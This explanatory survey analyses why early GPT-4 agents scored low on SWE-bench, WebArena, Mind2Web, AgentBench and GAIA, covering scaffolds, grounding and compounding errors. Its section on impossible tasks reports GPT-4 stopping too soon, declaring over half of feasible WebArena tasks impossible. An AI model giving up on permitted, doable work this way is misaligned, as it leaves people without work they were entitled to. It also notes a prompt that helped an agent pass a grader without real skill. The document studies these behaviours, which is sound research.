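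Agentless would have beaten SWE-agent even without running any code. This is surprising because the ability to run commands had seemed to be the main change in SWE-agent. A newer model does not seem to be the reason, since SWE-agent scored almost the same with GPT-4o as with GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the benefit must have come from what Agentless did before testing, when it narrowed the search in stages, showed the model small pieces of code, used a forgiving format for edits and made many attempts. Xia and colleagues did not test a single attempt, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from making many. With four patches per issue instead of 40, Agentless still resolved 80 issues, down from 96.

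Running tests helped even when the tests were poor. The model wrote a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of these tests passed on the developers' own fix. Choosing better among the candidate patches could have solved more issues, because at least one candidate was correct for 126 issues (42%).

So a GPT-4-class model could do far better than in the one-pass test without being free to choose its own actions. SWE-agent and Agentless both gave it a way to find the code, an easier way to edit it and more than one chance, and these seem to have mattered more than autonomy. But on issues that gave no clue about where the bug was, several commercial agents did better than Agentless, probably because they could keep searching as they learned more.

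### Whether newer models need special commands

In 2025 the SWE-agent team released *mini swe agent*, a much simpler agent written in about 100 lines of Python. Its only tool was bash, the standard Linux shell, and it scored over 74% on SWE-bench Verified. The developers write on its project page that they had heavily emphasized special interfaces in 2024, but that with more capable models "a lot of this is not needed at all". The SWE-bench team now uses this agent to compare models under the same minimal conditions.

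*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) treats this result and SWE-agent's 10.7-point gain as support for incompatible claims about what coding agents need. The two results are easier to reconcile if an agent's needs depend on its model. Developers have not settled on one design. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found that the number of tools per agent ranged from one to more than 18.

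In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models on SWE-bench Verified, once with tools for reading, searching and editing files and once with only bash. Three of the models were different sizes of Nemotron-3, Nvidia's open model family.

| Model | With special tools | Bash only |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% |
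| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% |

The smallest Nemotron model needed the tools, while the largest did better without them, at about half the cost. When the smallest model had only bash, it often tried to call tools from its training that did not exist in this setup. Mistral's model was an exception. It was the best of the four with the tools, but with only bash it ended a third of its runs without editing a file. So familiarity with the shell seems to matter as well as general ability. The tools also came with automatic checks on edits, much like SWE-agent's, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the checks from that of the tools themselves.

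In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave three models 65 issues and ten attempts at each issue with each of six sets of tools. Adding simple commands for searching, viewing and editing to bash hardly changed the share of attempts that succeeded, but it made success more repeatable. The estimated chance of solving an issue nine times out of nine rose from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, and from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is probably because the models made fewer malformed commands and broken edits, which SWE-agent's editor was also meant to prevent.

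Outside programming, *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared interfaces on two benchmarks of office work. Agents with bash scored higher than agents without a shell, and adding special tools to bash produced no detectable gain.

Most of this evidence suggests that SWE-agent's commands made up for weaknesses that the strongest models no longer have. But even a strong model needs its history shortened when its context window is small. Fan and colleagues limited the largest Nemotron model to 32,000 tokens and ended each run when the history no longer fitted. It resolved 6.4% of the issues, compared with between 51% and 58% when they used any of four methods for shortening the history. With 128,000 tokens, the same methods added only five to eight percentage points.

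Shortening the history raised SWE-agent's score by three points with GPT-4 Turbo, which could take in 128,000 tokens. The original GPT-4 of 2023 could take in about 33,000 at most, so an agent built on it would probably have depended far more on how its scaffold handled old outputs.

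## Reading a web page and choosing what to click

GPT-4 could act in WebArena and see the results, so its score of 14.41% needs a different explanation from the 1.96% on SWE-bench. A web agent can choose the wrong next step, or choose the right one and then click the wrong element. The WebArena score does not separate these failures, but later experiments with models of the same generation give some idea of how common each was.

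### What the model received and returned

Zhou and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. At each step, its prompt first described the allowed actions and set a few rules, such as issuing only one action at a time. Two worked examples followed. In one, the task is to find the price of a fax machine, which the page lists at $279.49, and the right response is to stop and give that price. In the other, the task is to find restaurants on a map. The prompt then gave the accessibility tree of the current page, the page's address, the open tabs, the task and the previous action.

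The model wrote a few sentences of reasoning and ended with one command, such as `click [1582]` for the "Add to Cart" button. To search the map, it would write `type [164] [restaurants near ABC] [1]`, where 164 is the number of the search box and the final 1 makes the software press Enter. Because the elements are numbered, choosing one is a multiple-choice question. WebArena also accepts screen coordinates, which are much harder to use for a model that reads only text.

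The tree leaves out the pictures and most of the layout. A person can see at a glance which price goes with which product, but the model has to work this out from the order and nesting of the lines.

The prompt also limited the agent to the current page and its last action, although WebArena's formal definition allows an agent to use every earlier page and action. Tasks such as adding up several orders were very awkward because the prompt left out the model's earlier reasoning. SWE-agent's prompt kept far more of the agent's history.

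GPT-4 sometimes missed things that were in the tree. In one run it typed "DMV area" into a search box, and although the next tree showed the phrase already there, it kept retyping it until it ran out of steps. Asked in another task for the best-selling product of 2022, it took the answer from a list of recent purchases on the back office's home page instead of generating a sales report for the year. Zhou and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that training on conversations caused these errors. They reasoned that a chat model learns to respond to what is immediately in front of it, and that small differences in wording seldom matter in conversation.

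WebArena tested whether reasoning before each action helped, but only with GPT-3.5. The model's score rose from 6.41% to 8.75%, a gain of 19 tasks. The separate figures for possible and impossible tasks imply that seven of these were tasks the model correctly declared impossible. When the prompt did not mention impossible tasks, the gain was about one percentage point. So reasoning seems to have helped GPT-3.5 a little, and it's unclear how much it helped GPT-4.

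### Planning and grounding

Planning means deciding what to do next, such as opening the sales reports, and grounding means turning that decision into the exact element to click or text to type. WebArena's agent did both in a single response. If it clicked the wrong button, it might have planned to click that button, or it might have planned to click another and given the wrong number.

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) separated choosing an action from finding the element to click. Its agent, SeeAct, used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V received a screenshot of the page and described the next action in words, for example "move the cursor over the 'Find Your Truck' button and perform a click". A separate stage then had to find the button. Screenshots also used fewer tokens than code. One page in the paper took 1,445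 tokens as an image and would have taken 186,490 as raw code.

Zheng and colleagues compared three ways for the agent to find the element. In the first, GPT-4V described the element's text and type, and the software searched the page for a match. In the second, GPT-4V chose from a written list after a small ranking model had narrowed the page down to 50 candidates. In the third, GPT-4V read a number from a labelled box drawn around the element in the screenshot. For comparison, people also read GPT-4V's description and identified the element it described.

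They first tried these methods on saved pages from Mind2Web, with three groups of 30 tasks. A step counted as correct only if both the element and the operation matched the recorded solution.

| How the agent found the element | Correct steps, range over the three groups |
|---|---|
| Search for the described text and type | 12–19% |
| Numbered boxes on the screenshot | 14–24% |
| Choice from a written list | 33–42% |
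| A person identified it | 62–65% |

The boxes worked badly, although similar labels had worked well on ordinary photographs. The researchers examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right action but the agent had picked the wrong element. In 54 of them, the element had no box, and GPT-4V made up a number when it should have answered "NA". In the other 46, it matched the right box with the wrong label, often a neighbour's. With the written list, GPT-4V tended to take the first of several buttons with identical text, such as "Schedule". WebArena's numbered tree has the same problem.

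### When a person did the clicking

Zheng and colleagues then ran 90 of the tasks on live websites, where a person watched every step and judged the result. GPT-4V completed 34 tasks (37.8%) when it chose elements from the list and 46 (51.1%) when a person carried out the actions it described. Text-only GPT-4 (the November 2023 Turbo version) completed 13.3%.

The paper calls grounding a major challenge, and the results for single steps support that, but planning looks like the bigger problem for whole tasks. GPT-4V failed on 56 tasks when it used the list and on 44 when a person did the clicking, so perfect grounding would have removed only about a fifth of the failures. Most of the rest presumably came from misreading the page or choosing the wrong step.

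This split is rough. With only 90 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. GPT-4V also worked under different conditions in the two runs. When a person did the clicking, it saw one screen at a time and could ask to scroll. In the other run, it could choose only from elements that the ranking model had selected, so some of its grounding errors may have been the ranking model's. A person may also have understood a description too vague for any software to use, which would make GPT-4V's planning look better than it was.

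The 24-point gap between text-only GPT-4 and GPT-4V is even harder to interpret. Text-only GPT-4 worked with a different prompt and fewer actions, and it did not describe its intention before choosing an element. Seeing the page probably helped GPT-4V, but these other differences may explain part of the gap.

The tasks were also narrower than WebArena's. For safety, the researchers did not let the agents log in or make final submissions, and they closed pop-up advertisements by hand. WebArena's agent starts logged in and often has to post, edit or buy something.

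The same study shows that scoring against a fixed answer key can greatly understate what an agent can do. With a person's help, GPT-4V completed 51.1% of the tasks on live sites but only 13.3% on saved pages. The saved version accepted only the recorded route and gave the agent no chance to correct a mistake.

### Written instructions for each site

If planning was the main weakness, telling the model how to do common tasks should help a lot. *SteP* (Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues, 2023) tried this on WebArena with GPT-4 Turbo preview. It used 14 hand-written "policies", each a prompt with instructions for one kind of task, such as searching past orders or finding a forum.

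Suppose the task is to find how much the user spent at the shop on 19 April 2023. The agent starts with a general prompt that lists the policies, and calls the one for searching orders. That policy's prompt tells the model to open "My Account" and then "My Orders", move through the pages by date, note each amount, and add the amounts step by step. The policy then returns the answer to the general prompt. A policy can also call another policy. The software keeps unfinished policies in a stack, with the active one on top, and each has its own history of actions and pages.

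SteP scored 33.5%, compared with 14.9% for the best earlier GPT-4 agent. Sodhi and colleagues also put the policies' instructions and examples into one long prompt to test whether the instructions alone explained the higher score.

| GPT-4 Turbo with | Score on WebArena |
|---|---|
| Instructions in one prompt of up to 4,000 tokens | 20% |
| Instructions in one prompt of up to 8,000 tokens | 23% |
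| Separate policies of up to 4,000 tokens each | 33% |

So it mattered that the model saw only the instructions relevant to the current job. Doubling the length of the single prompt added just three points and worsened performance on some kinds of task. SteP took more steps per task than the long-prompt agent, but its successful runs used about 23,000 tokens, compared with 52,000.

The gains were largest where the policies covered the most tasks. The score rose from 11% to 59% on the forum, but only from 10% to 24% on the back office. By the paper's count, the 14 policies covered at least 50 of 170 task types. Sodhi and colleagues list having to write policies by hand as a limitation, since someone has to know each new site well enough to identify its common tasks and explain them.

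### Fewer actions and a cleaner page

*AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave the model no worked examples or site-specific instructions, and changed only the actions it could take and how pages were presented to it. Yang and colleagues ran both this agent and the earlier ones on the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. WebArena's original agent scored 16.5%, SteP 33.3% and AgentOccam 43.1%. They corrected some of WebArena's graders before scoring all three agents, so the scores are comparable with each other but not exactly with those from 2023.

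They added their changes one at a time, each on top of the ones before:

| Agent | Score | Steps per task | Page tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena's original agent | 16.5% | 6.2 | 2,210 |
| + fewer, simpler actions | 25.9% | 13.3 | 1,652 |
| + whole page, no scrolling | 31.7% | 12.7 | 3,376 |
| + tidier page text | 37.1% | 12.0 | 2,891 |
| + selected parts of earlier pages | 38.2% | 8.6 | 3,051 |
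| + planning commands (AgentOccam) | 43.1% | 9.0 | 2,931 |

The biggest gain came from removing actions. The original agent could hover, press key combinations, switch tabs and type in web addresses, and it often used these actions badly. It typed in an address 511 times, although it had little information about which address led to which page. Yang and colleagues removed these actions and added commands for writing a note and returning to the home page. The agent then clicked three times as often and ran for twice as many steps. Some of the gain may therefore have come from taking more steps rather than from making better choices at each one.

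Scrolling had also distracted the model, which tended to scroll up and down when it had no clear next step. Showing the whole page raised the score by almost six points, with the largest gain on the forum, from 33% to 53%. Showing whole files had hurt SWE-agent, but these pages averaged only about 3,400 tokens. The next change merged repeated labels, such as a link and separate text that both read "My Account", and turned tables into a simpler format.

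The agent also began to list the elements that mattered on each page, and later prompts repeated only those and their neighbours. It completed only nine more tasks with this change, which could be chance, but the average run fell from 12 steps to under nine. Finally, two planning commands let the model start a new sub-plan or abandon one that was failing. The model used them only 81 times across the whole benchmark, yet the score rose by almost five points. Starting a new sub-plan also removed the pages of earlier sub-plans from the prompt, so the commands themselves may not account for the whole gain.

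Some failures came from WebArena's software rather than the model's choices. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to carry out a valid click or typing command, and they partly repaired it. They also let the agent choose an option from a drop-down menu with a single click. They did not measure the effect of these repairs separately.

The same series of changes also helped Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, raising its score on 190 of the tasks from 11.6% to 33.7%. On real websites, AgentOccam completed 54.3% of 129 tasks, compared with 51.9% for Agent-E, a more elaborate system.

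AgentOccam did no better than the original agent on the 48 tasks that involved more than one website. It completed 14.6% of them and the original agent completed 16.7%, a difference of one task.

### Do site-specific instructions reveal ability or supply it?

SteP and AgentOccam both show that GPT-4 Turbo could do far more on WebArena than the original setup suggested, but they are evidence of different abilities. SteP's prompts contain facts about the test sites that the model would otherwise have had to discover. One tells it to sort products by adding `?product_list_order=price` to the page's address. Another says that the map does not recognize "CMU" as an abbreviation for Carnegie Mellon University. The prompt for orders says that a delivery address cannot be changed and that the model should reply "N/A", so the model can complete such a task without looking at the site.

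Sodhi and colleagues also designed the policies by grouping similar tasks, and they report no separate set of unseen WebArena tasks. One of their examples shows how to search for a customer by the phone number 8015551212, which also appears in a WebArena test task. The example does not give the customer's name, but it is still closer to the test than an example should be.

This kind of help is defensible. New employees are also told where to find the sales reports, and needing to be told doesn't mean they can't do the job. The model still had to read the pages, find the right elements and combine the results. SteP's score is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo could follow a procedure on a website, but much weaker evidence that it could work out the procedure on an unfamiliar site, which is closer to what WebArena was designed to test.

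When Yang and colleagues added SteP's instructions to AgentOccam, its score fell from 43.1% to 41.1%. It should have risen if the instructions had simply brought out more of the model's ability. The score rose from 40.6% to 46.5% on the shop tasks but fell from 61.3% to 50.9% on the forum tasks. In one forum task, the agent had already reached a suitable section but kept leaving it to look at the alphabetical list, as instructed.

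An instruction can help an agent pass a task by giving it information about the test, without making it any better at using a website. One shop task asks the agent to "draft" an email requesting a coupon, and the grader looks for the text in an unsent form. AgentOccam sent the email and failed. SteP's agent passed because its prompt told it not to press the submit button.

AgentOccam's general changes are therefore better evidence of an elicitation gap, the difference between a model's score and what it could have scored with a better setup. AgentOccam scored 26.6 points higher than the original agent with the same model and graders. In another variant, the model proposed several actions at each step and a second call to GPT-4 Turbo picked one. This raised the score to 45.7%, which suggests that there was more to gain. The model must sometimes have proposed a better action than the one it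 would otherwise have taken.

Yang and colleagues did not run AgentOccam on the GPT-4 of June 2023, so we can't tell whether it could have scored 43%. With the original scaffold, the newer model did only slightly better than the old one, which suggests that the model upgrade alone helped little. But a newer model may also be better at using a good scaffold. Even with their changes, GPT-4 Turbo failed on more than half of the tasks.

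## Errors over many steps, and stopping too soon

Most tasks in WebArena and GAIA take several actions, and one mistake can fail the task, so a model that usually chooses the right action can still have a low score. On WebArena, GPT-4 also gave up on many tasks that were possible, and a sentence in its instructions encouraged it to.

### How small errors multiply

Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and that any mistake fails the task. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances on the next, the chance of completing the task is

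*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

For a task of ten steps, a score of 15% implies that *p* is about 0.83, and the human score of 78% on WebArena implies about 0.976. On these assumptions, GPT-4 made mistakes on about 17% of its steps and people on about 2.4% of theirs.

| Chance of getting a step right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 39% | 16% | 2% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
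| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 97.6% | 89% | 78% | 62% |

A model that raises its success rate per step from 83% to 90% more than doubles its score on ten-step tasks. Doubling the number of steps squares the chance of success, which lowers it. GPT-4's score on GAIA fell steeply from level to level as the questions needed more steps.

Ten steps is only an example. If the tasks had five steps, a score of 15% would mean the model got just 68% of the steps right.

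### What the formula leaves out

An agent that clicks the wrong link can often go back. If it repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, its chance of getting through each step rises to *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*. With *p* at 0.83, an agent that repaired half its mistakes would complete 41% of ten-step tasks, and one that repaired 86% would do as well as the people did. We therefore can't tell from the final scores whether people made fewer mistakes than GPT-4 or fixed more of them. Some mistakes are also harder to fix. Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent that places the wrong order needs several more steps to cancel it.

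Steps also differ in difficulty. If nine steps each have a 99% chance of success and the tenth has a 16% chance, the average is about 91%. The formula would predict a score of 38%, but the real chance is 15%. Differences between tasks have the opposite effect, making the real score higher than the formula predicts. A model that gets 95% of steps right on half the tasks and 60% on the other half averages 77.5%, which suggests a score of 8% on ten-step tasks. It would complete 30%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

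Finally, one mistake can make another more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment that gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew. The models were more likely to make mistakes when the context already contained their own mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model think before answering reduced it. Later mistakes make no difference if the first one already guarantees failure, so this effect matters mainly because it makes recovery less likely.

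Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a version of the formula to METR's results on 170 tasks, replacing the number of steps with the time a person needs for the task. If an agent completes half of the tasks that take a person one hour, it should complete a quarter of those that take two. The formula fitted the data about as well as METR's more complicated curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks, so the formula predicts an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks. METR estimated that it reached 80% at 15 minutes. Ord saw the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

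People's success rate fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks (Ord's figure of 6.25% seems to be a mistake, since 12 hours is eight half-lives). People may have been better at fixing mistakes, or the average may have combined people of different ability, which would also slow the decline.

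According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord has since changed position and now thinks that an agent's failure rate probably falls as it gets further into a task. Zhao shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. A better test is to give a model short and long versions of the same task and compare its accuracy on the steps they share. In each of Zhao's four experiments of this kind, which used two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy on the shared first steps. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that the model had to read in the long versions.

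So the formula explains well why long tasks are hard, but a value of *p* calculated from a final score is a poor measure of how often a model makes mistakes.

### Single steps and whole tasks in Mind2Web

Mind2Web provides a more direct test, because Deng and colleagues scored both single steps and whole tasks. At every step, they gave the model the correct list of earlier actions, even if it had chosen different ones. An early mistake therefore could not mislead the model later, but the model could not recover from it either. A task counted as a success only if every step was right.

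The average task had 7.3 actions. The table compares *p* to the power of 7.3 with the actual results for GPT-4 and for Flan-T5 XL, an open model that the researchers trained on other Mind2Web tasks.

| Model and test set | Tasks | Steps right | Whole tasks predicted | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, new tasks | 50 | 36.2% | 0.06% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4, new websites | 50 | 30.1% | 0.02% | 2.0% |
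| GPT-4, new kinds of website | 50 | 26.4% | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| Flan-T5 XL, new tasks | 252 | 52.0% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Flan-T5 XL, new websites | 177 | 38.9% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Flan-T5 XL, new kinds of website | 912 | 39.6% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4's 2% is a single task in each set, which is weak evidence on its own. Flan-T5 XL completed 48 tasks in all, which is better evidence. As the formula predicts, a model can get a third or half of the steps right and still complete almost no tasks, but the formula's predictions for Flan-T5 XL are between 6 and 50 times too low. Recovery from errors cannot explain the difference, because the test did not allow it. The likely reason is that some tasks were much shorter or easier than others.

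GPT-4's errors per step were also partly due to the setup. As in SeeAct, a ranking model picked 50 candidate elements from each page, but these included the correct element for 85% to 89% of steps. By the formula, even a model that always chose correctly from the candidates would have completed only 31% to 42% of the tasks. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-4 only the top ten candidates, which lowered the share of tasks it could complete even further.

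The models chose from small groups of candidate elements, each with a "None" option for when the right element was missing. GPT-3.5 picked the right element only about 20% of the time. Deng and colleagues suspected that it chose "None" too readily, which meant that the task could not continue from the current page. GPT-4 later did something similar on WebArena.

Some of the steps marked wrong in the table may also have been reasonable, since the answer key accepted only the recorded route. *WebCanvas* (2024) reported that a model trained on Mind2Web lost its lead over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when tested on live websites instead of saved pages, though some of the sites had probably changed since the pages were saved.

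### How runs ended in AgentBench

A per-step score does not show what an agent does after a mistake. Liu and colleagues recorded how each AgentBench run ended. "Invalid format" means the model did not write its answer in the required form. "Invalid action" means the form was right but the action was not allowed. "Step limit" means the model used up its turns or kept repeating itself. The figures are averages over all 27 models.

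| Environment | Ended normally | Invalid format | Invalid action | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux terminal | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
| Database | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Card game | 51.2% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Household tasks in a text game | 13.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
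| Web shopping | 54.9% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Web browsing | 56.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% |

The remaining runs, at most 3.5% in any environment, exceeded the context window. This happened only to two older OpenAI models that could take in about 2,000 tokens. The scaffold kept the other models within their limits by dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 3,500 tokens. An agent that has lost its early messages may repeat work it has already done, so some runs listed in the table as hitting the step limit may have done so because of lost messages.

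Liu and colleagues conclude that runs went unfinished mainly because agents reached the step limit, and that this indicates weak reasoning and decision-making. That seems fair for the knowledge graph, where agents had to find facts through a series of queries. It is less convincing for the puzzles, where agents asked yes-or-no questions to work out a story. The puzzle score was the share of the story the agent had worked out when its turns ran out, so an agent that reached the limit had not necessarily failed.

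Many runs that ended normally also failed. In the Linux terminal, three quarters of the runs ended normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%, so most of these agents must have finished with a wrong answer or an incomplete job, apparently without noticing. On the household tasks, 13.1% of runs ended normally and the average success rate was 13.0%, presumably because the game ends when the agent has completed the task.

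The averages don't represent GPT-4 well, because most of the models were much weaker. GPT-4 completed 78% of the household tasks, although most runs by the 27 models on those tasks ended in an invalid action. Commercial models hit the step limit in 25% of runs and ended with an invalid format or action in about 11%. For open models, the figures were 37% and 24%.

GPT-4 had trouble with the database tasks, completing 32.0% of them, compared with 36.7% for GPT-3.5. The format check was strict and allowed no second try. In one run, GPT-4 had to change a team's capacity to 45,000. It explained how an update command works, gave a general template, and said it would now carry out the operation, but never wrote the command. Liu and colleagues think that models fall back on patterns from their training in such cases. If the scaffold had returned an error message, as WebArena's did, some of these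 runs might have succeeded.

### Completing one version of a task but not another

WebArena's tasks come from templates, each of which produces several versions of a task. An agent that completed one version usually could not complete the others. Zhou and colleagues report that, in the runs without the sentence about impossible tasks, GPT-4 completed every version for only four of 61 templates, and GPT-3.5 did so for none.

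The 61 templates seem to be those on which a model succeeded at least once, since the first version of the paper gives the equivalent result as one out of 41 and describes the 41 that way. If so, GPT-4 fully solved four of the 241 templates, or less than 2%.

The successes were still more concentrated than chance would suggest. With the same 14.41% chance of success on every task, GPT-4 would have completed at least one version of nearly 100 templates, or somewhat fewer if the number of versions per template varied a lot. It completed some kinds of task some of the time and never completed many others.

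Versions of the same task can differ in difficulty. One template asks the agent to "fork" a code project, which means making a personal copy of it. GPT-4 forked a project called metaseq but failed to fork all of Facebook's projects. The second task takes far more steps, so the formula would predict that difference.

Chance also affected the results. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's choices, to a fairly high 1.0. They wanted to encourage exploration because, during development, their agents had often stopped early. The randomness does not seem to have lowered the average score, since GPT-3.5 completed 50 tasks at this setting and 51 at a temperature of zero. But it could have affected which tasks an agent completed, and without repeated runs we can't tell how often GPT-4 would have failed a task it had just passed.

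### The sentence about impossible tasks

Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible, and the correct response is to stop and answer "N/A". The original prompt included this instruction in its description of the "stop" command, beginning "If you believe the task is impossible to complete". The people who provided the human score had almost the same instructions, and they recognised all the impossible tasks they attempted.

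Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 often stopped too soon, declaring 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. When asked to fork Facebook's projects, it searched the site for "Facebook" and found no projects with that name. The same page had a link labelled "Users 1", which led to the account it needed, but GPT-4 concluded that there was nothing to fork and stopped.

The researchers then removed the sentence and ran the tasks again. GPT-4's reported success rates on impossible tasks, 77.78% and 44.44%, correspond to 28 and 16 out of 36 tasks. The other 776 tasks are feasible.

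| Tasks completed | GPT-4 with the sentence | GPT-4 without it | GPT-3.5 with the sentence | GPT-3.5 without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible (776) | 67 | 101 | 50 | 47 |
| Impossible (36) | 28 | 16 | 21 | 3 |
| All (812) | 95 (11.70%) | 117 (14.41%) | 71 (8.75%) | 50 (6.16%) |

Without the sentence, GPT-4 completed 34 more feasible tasks and recognised 12 fewer impossible ones, for a net gain of 22. Each condition was run only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the gain on feasible tasks is unlikely to be chance.

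GPT-3.5 did worse without the sentence. It completed about as many feasible tasks as before but recognised almost none of the impossible ones. Zhou and colleagues found that it tended instead to make up answers, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 24 tasks with the sentence and 67 without it, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

The benefit to GPT-4 also depends on the small share of impossible tasks. At the success rates in the table, the two prompts would have scored equally if about 12% of the tasks had been impossible, instead of 4.4%, and the original prompt would have scored higher if the share had been larger still. An agent that answered "N/A" to every task would have scored 4.4% on WebArena, almost a third of GPT-4's best result.

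The experiment also helps explain why GPT-4 scored only 10.59% (86 tasks) in the first version of the paper. The 54.9% figure (428 tasks) also comes from that version, so the original prompt presumably contained the sentence too. If so, removing it accounts for 22 of the 31 tasks that GPT-4 gained between the two versions. The other nine could have come from changes to the grader or the prompt, or from chance.

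### Failures that the wording did not cause

GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 428 tasks, but removing the sentence produced only 34 more successes on feasible tasks. GPT-4 would therefore probably have failed most of the 428 even if it had kept going.

The tasks GPT-4 gave up on also seem to have been harder than average. With the sentence in the prompt, it completed 67 of the roughly 350 feasible tasks that it did not declare impossible, or 19%. At the same rate, it would have completed about 80 of the others. This comparison is rough because the counts come from different runs. GPT-4 may also have given up on some feasible tasks without the sentence, since it still recognised 16 of the impossible ones. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often it did so.

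Even so, when GPT-4 called a task impossible, it was wrong about 15 times out of 16 (428 wrong cases and 28 correct ones). It could have checked another tab or tried a different search before stopping, as in the Facebook task, but the original prompt did not tell it to.

With the sentence in place, GPT-4 failed on 709 feasible tasks. Removing it reduced that number by about 5%, so the wording was a small cause of the low score. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the main causes were a lack of active exploration and poor recovery from failure. Their examples, such as the run in which GPT-4 kept retyping the same search, support this. But they did not count how many runs failed in each way, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 95% came from poor recovery rather than from misreading pages or planning badly. Later audits also found that some tasks and graders were faulty.

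WebArena's scaffold also contributed to the agent's poor recovery from errors. The prompt included only the most recent of the agent's past actions, which made it hard for GPT-4 to detect that it was repeating itself. The scaffold also ended a run after 30 steps, after three invalid actions in a row, or when the agent had repeated an action more than three times on the same page. The 30-step limit was probably not a major problem, since the original agent usually stopped well before reaching it, averaging about six steps per task when another team later ran it with GPT-4 Turbo.

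Researchers at METR saw similar behaviour in other kinds of task. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they compared 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 with runs by a later model. They found that models had become much better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information on their own initiative.

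## Tools and plugins on general-assistant questions

Most GAIA questions require information from outside the model. The annotators recorded that 355 of the 466 questions needed web browsing, 154 needed code or a calculator, 138 involved images, sound or video, and 129 required reading a file such as a spreadsheet. GPT-4 could do none of this without tools, so its score of 15% depends partly on which tools it had and who chose them.

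### How a person chose the tools

OpenAI had no API for GPT-4 with plugins, so Mialon and colleagues typed the questions into ChatGPT by hand. For each question, they guessed which abilities mattered most and turned on either the Advanced Data Analysis mode, which ran code and read uploaded files, or up to three third-party plugins. They often picked one plugin for reading links, one for browsing and one for calculation.

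The plugins often changed or disappeared from the store. OpenAI also withdrew its own browsing tool, which could get around paywalls, and later brought it back. In one published run, GPT-4 used the earlier version to find the color of the object that James Bond hides under at the end of *Goldfinger*. It searched for the ending, read a page, searched again for the color of the parachute, and correctly answered orange and white. The researchers could not reproduce the run with the new version.

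For these reasons, they called the score an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 might do with stable plugins that it selected automatically. "Oracle" has a weaker meaning here than in SWE-bench, where the oracle files were the ones that the real fix had edited. On GAIA, a person chose the plugins by best guess, and another choice might have worked better. That person also did part of the agent's job, and Mialon and colleagues describe the arrangement as a collaboration between a human and GPT-4.

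### The scores by level

| System | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | All (466) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no tools | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 7.0% |
| AutoGPT, using GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
| Web search by a person | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |

The last column is the weighted average, which for GPT-4 with plugins is

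(0.303 × 146 + 0.097 × 245 + 0 × 75) / 466 = 68 / 466 = 14.6%

which rounds to the well-known 15%. The first two rows are averages over three runs. For the web search, a person typed each question into a search engine and checked whether the first page of results was enough to work out the answer.

The plugin score of 30.3% does not match any whole number of correct answers out of 146, since 44 would be 30.1% and 45 would be 30.8%. The Level 2 figure has the same problem. The team may have tested the plugins on only some of the questions, or on an earlier version of the set, but they do not explain the mismatch. AutoGPT's percentages do correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, 21 and 1.

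Plugins more than tripled GPT-4's score on both Level 1 and Level 2. Without them, it sometimes answered browsing questions from memory, but otherwise it could only give up. When asked for the city where a set of Vietnamese insect specimens ended up, GPT-4 without tools replied that it could not browse the internet. With browsing, it found the city, Saint Petersburg, in the title of a catalogue after a single search.

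### One question and the tools it needs

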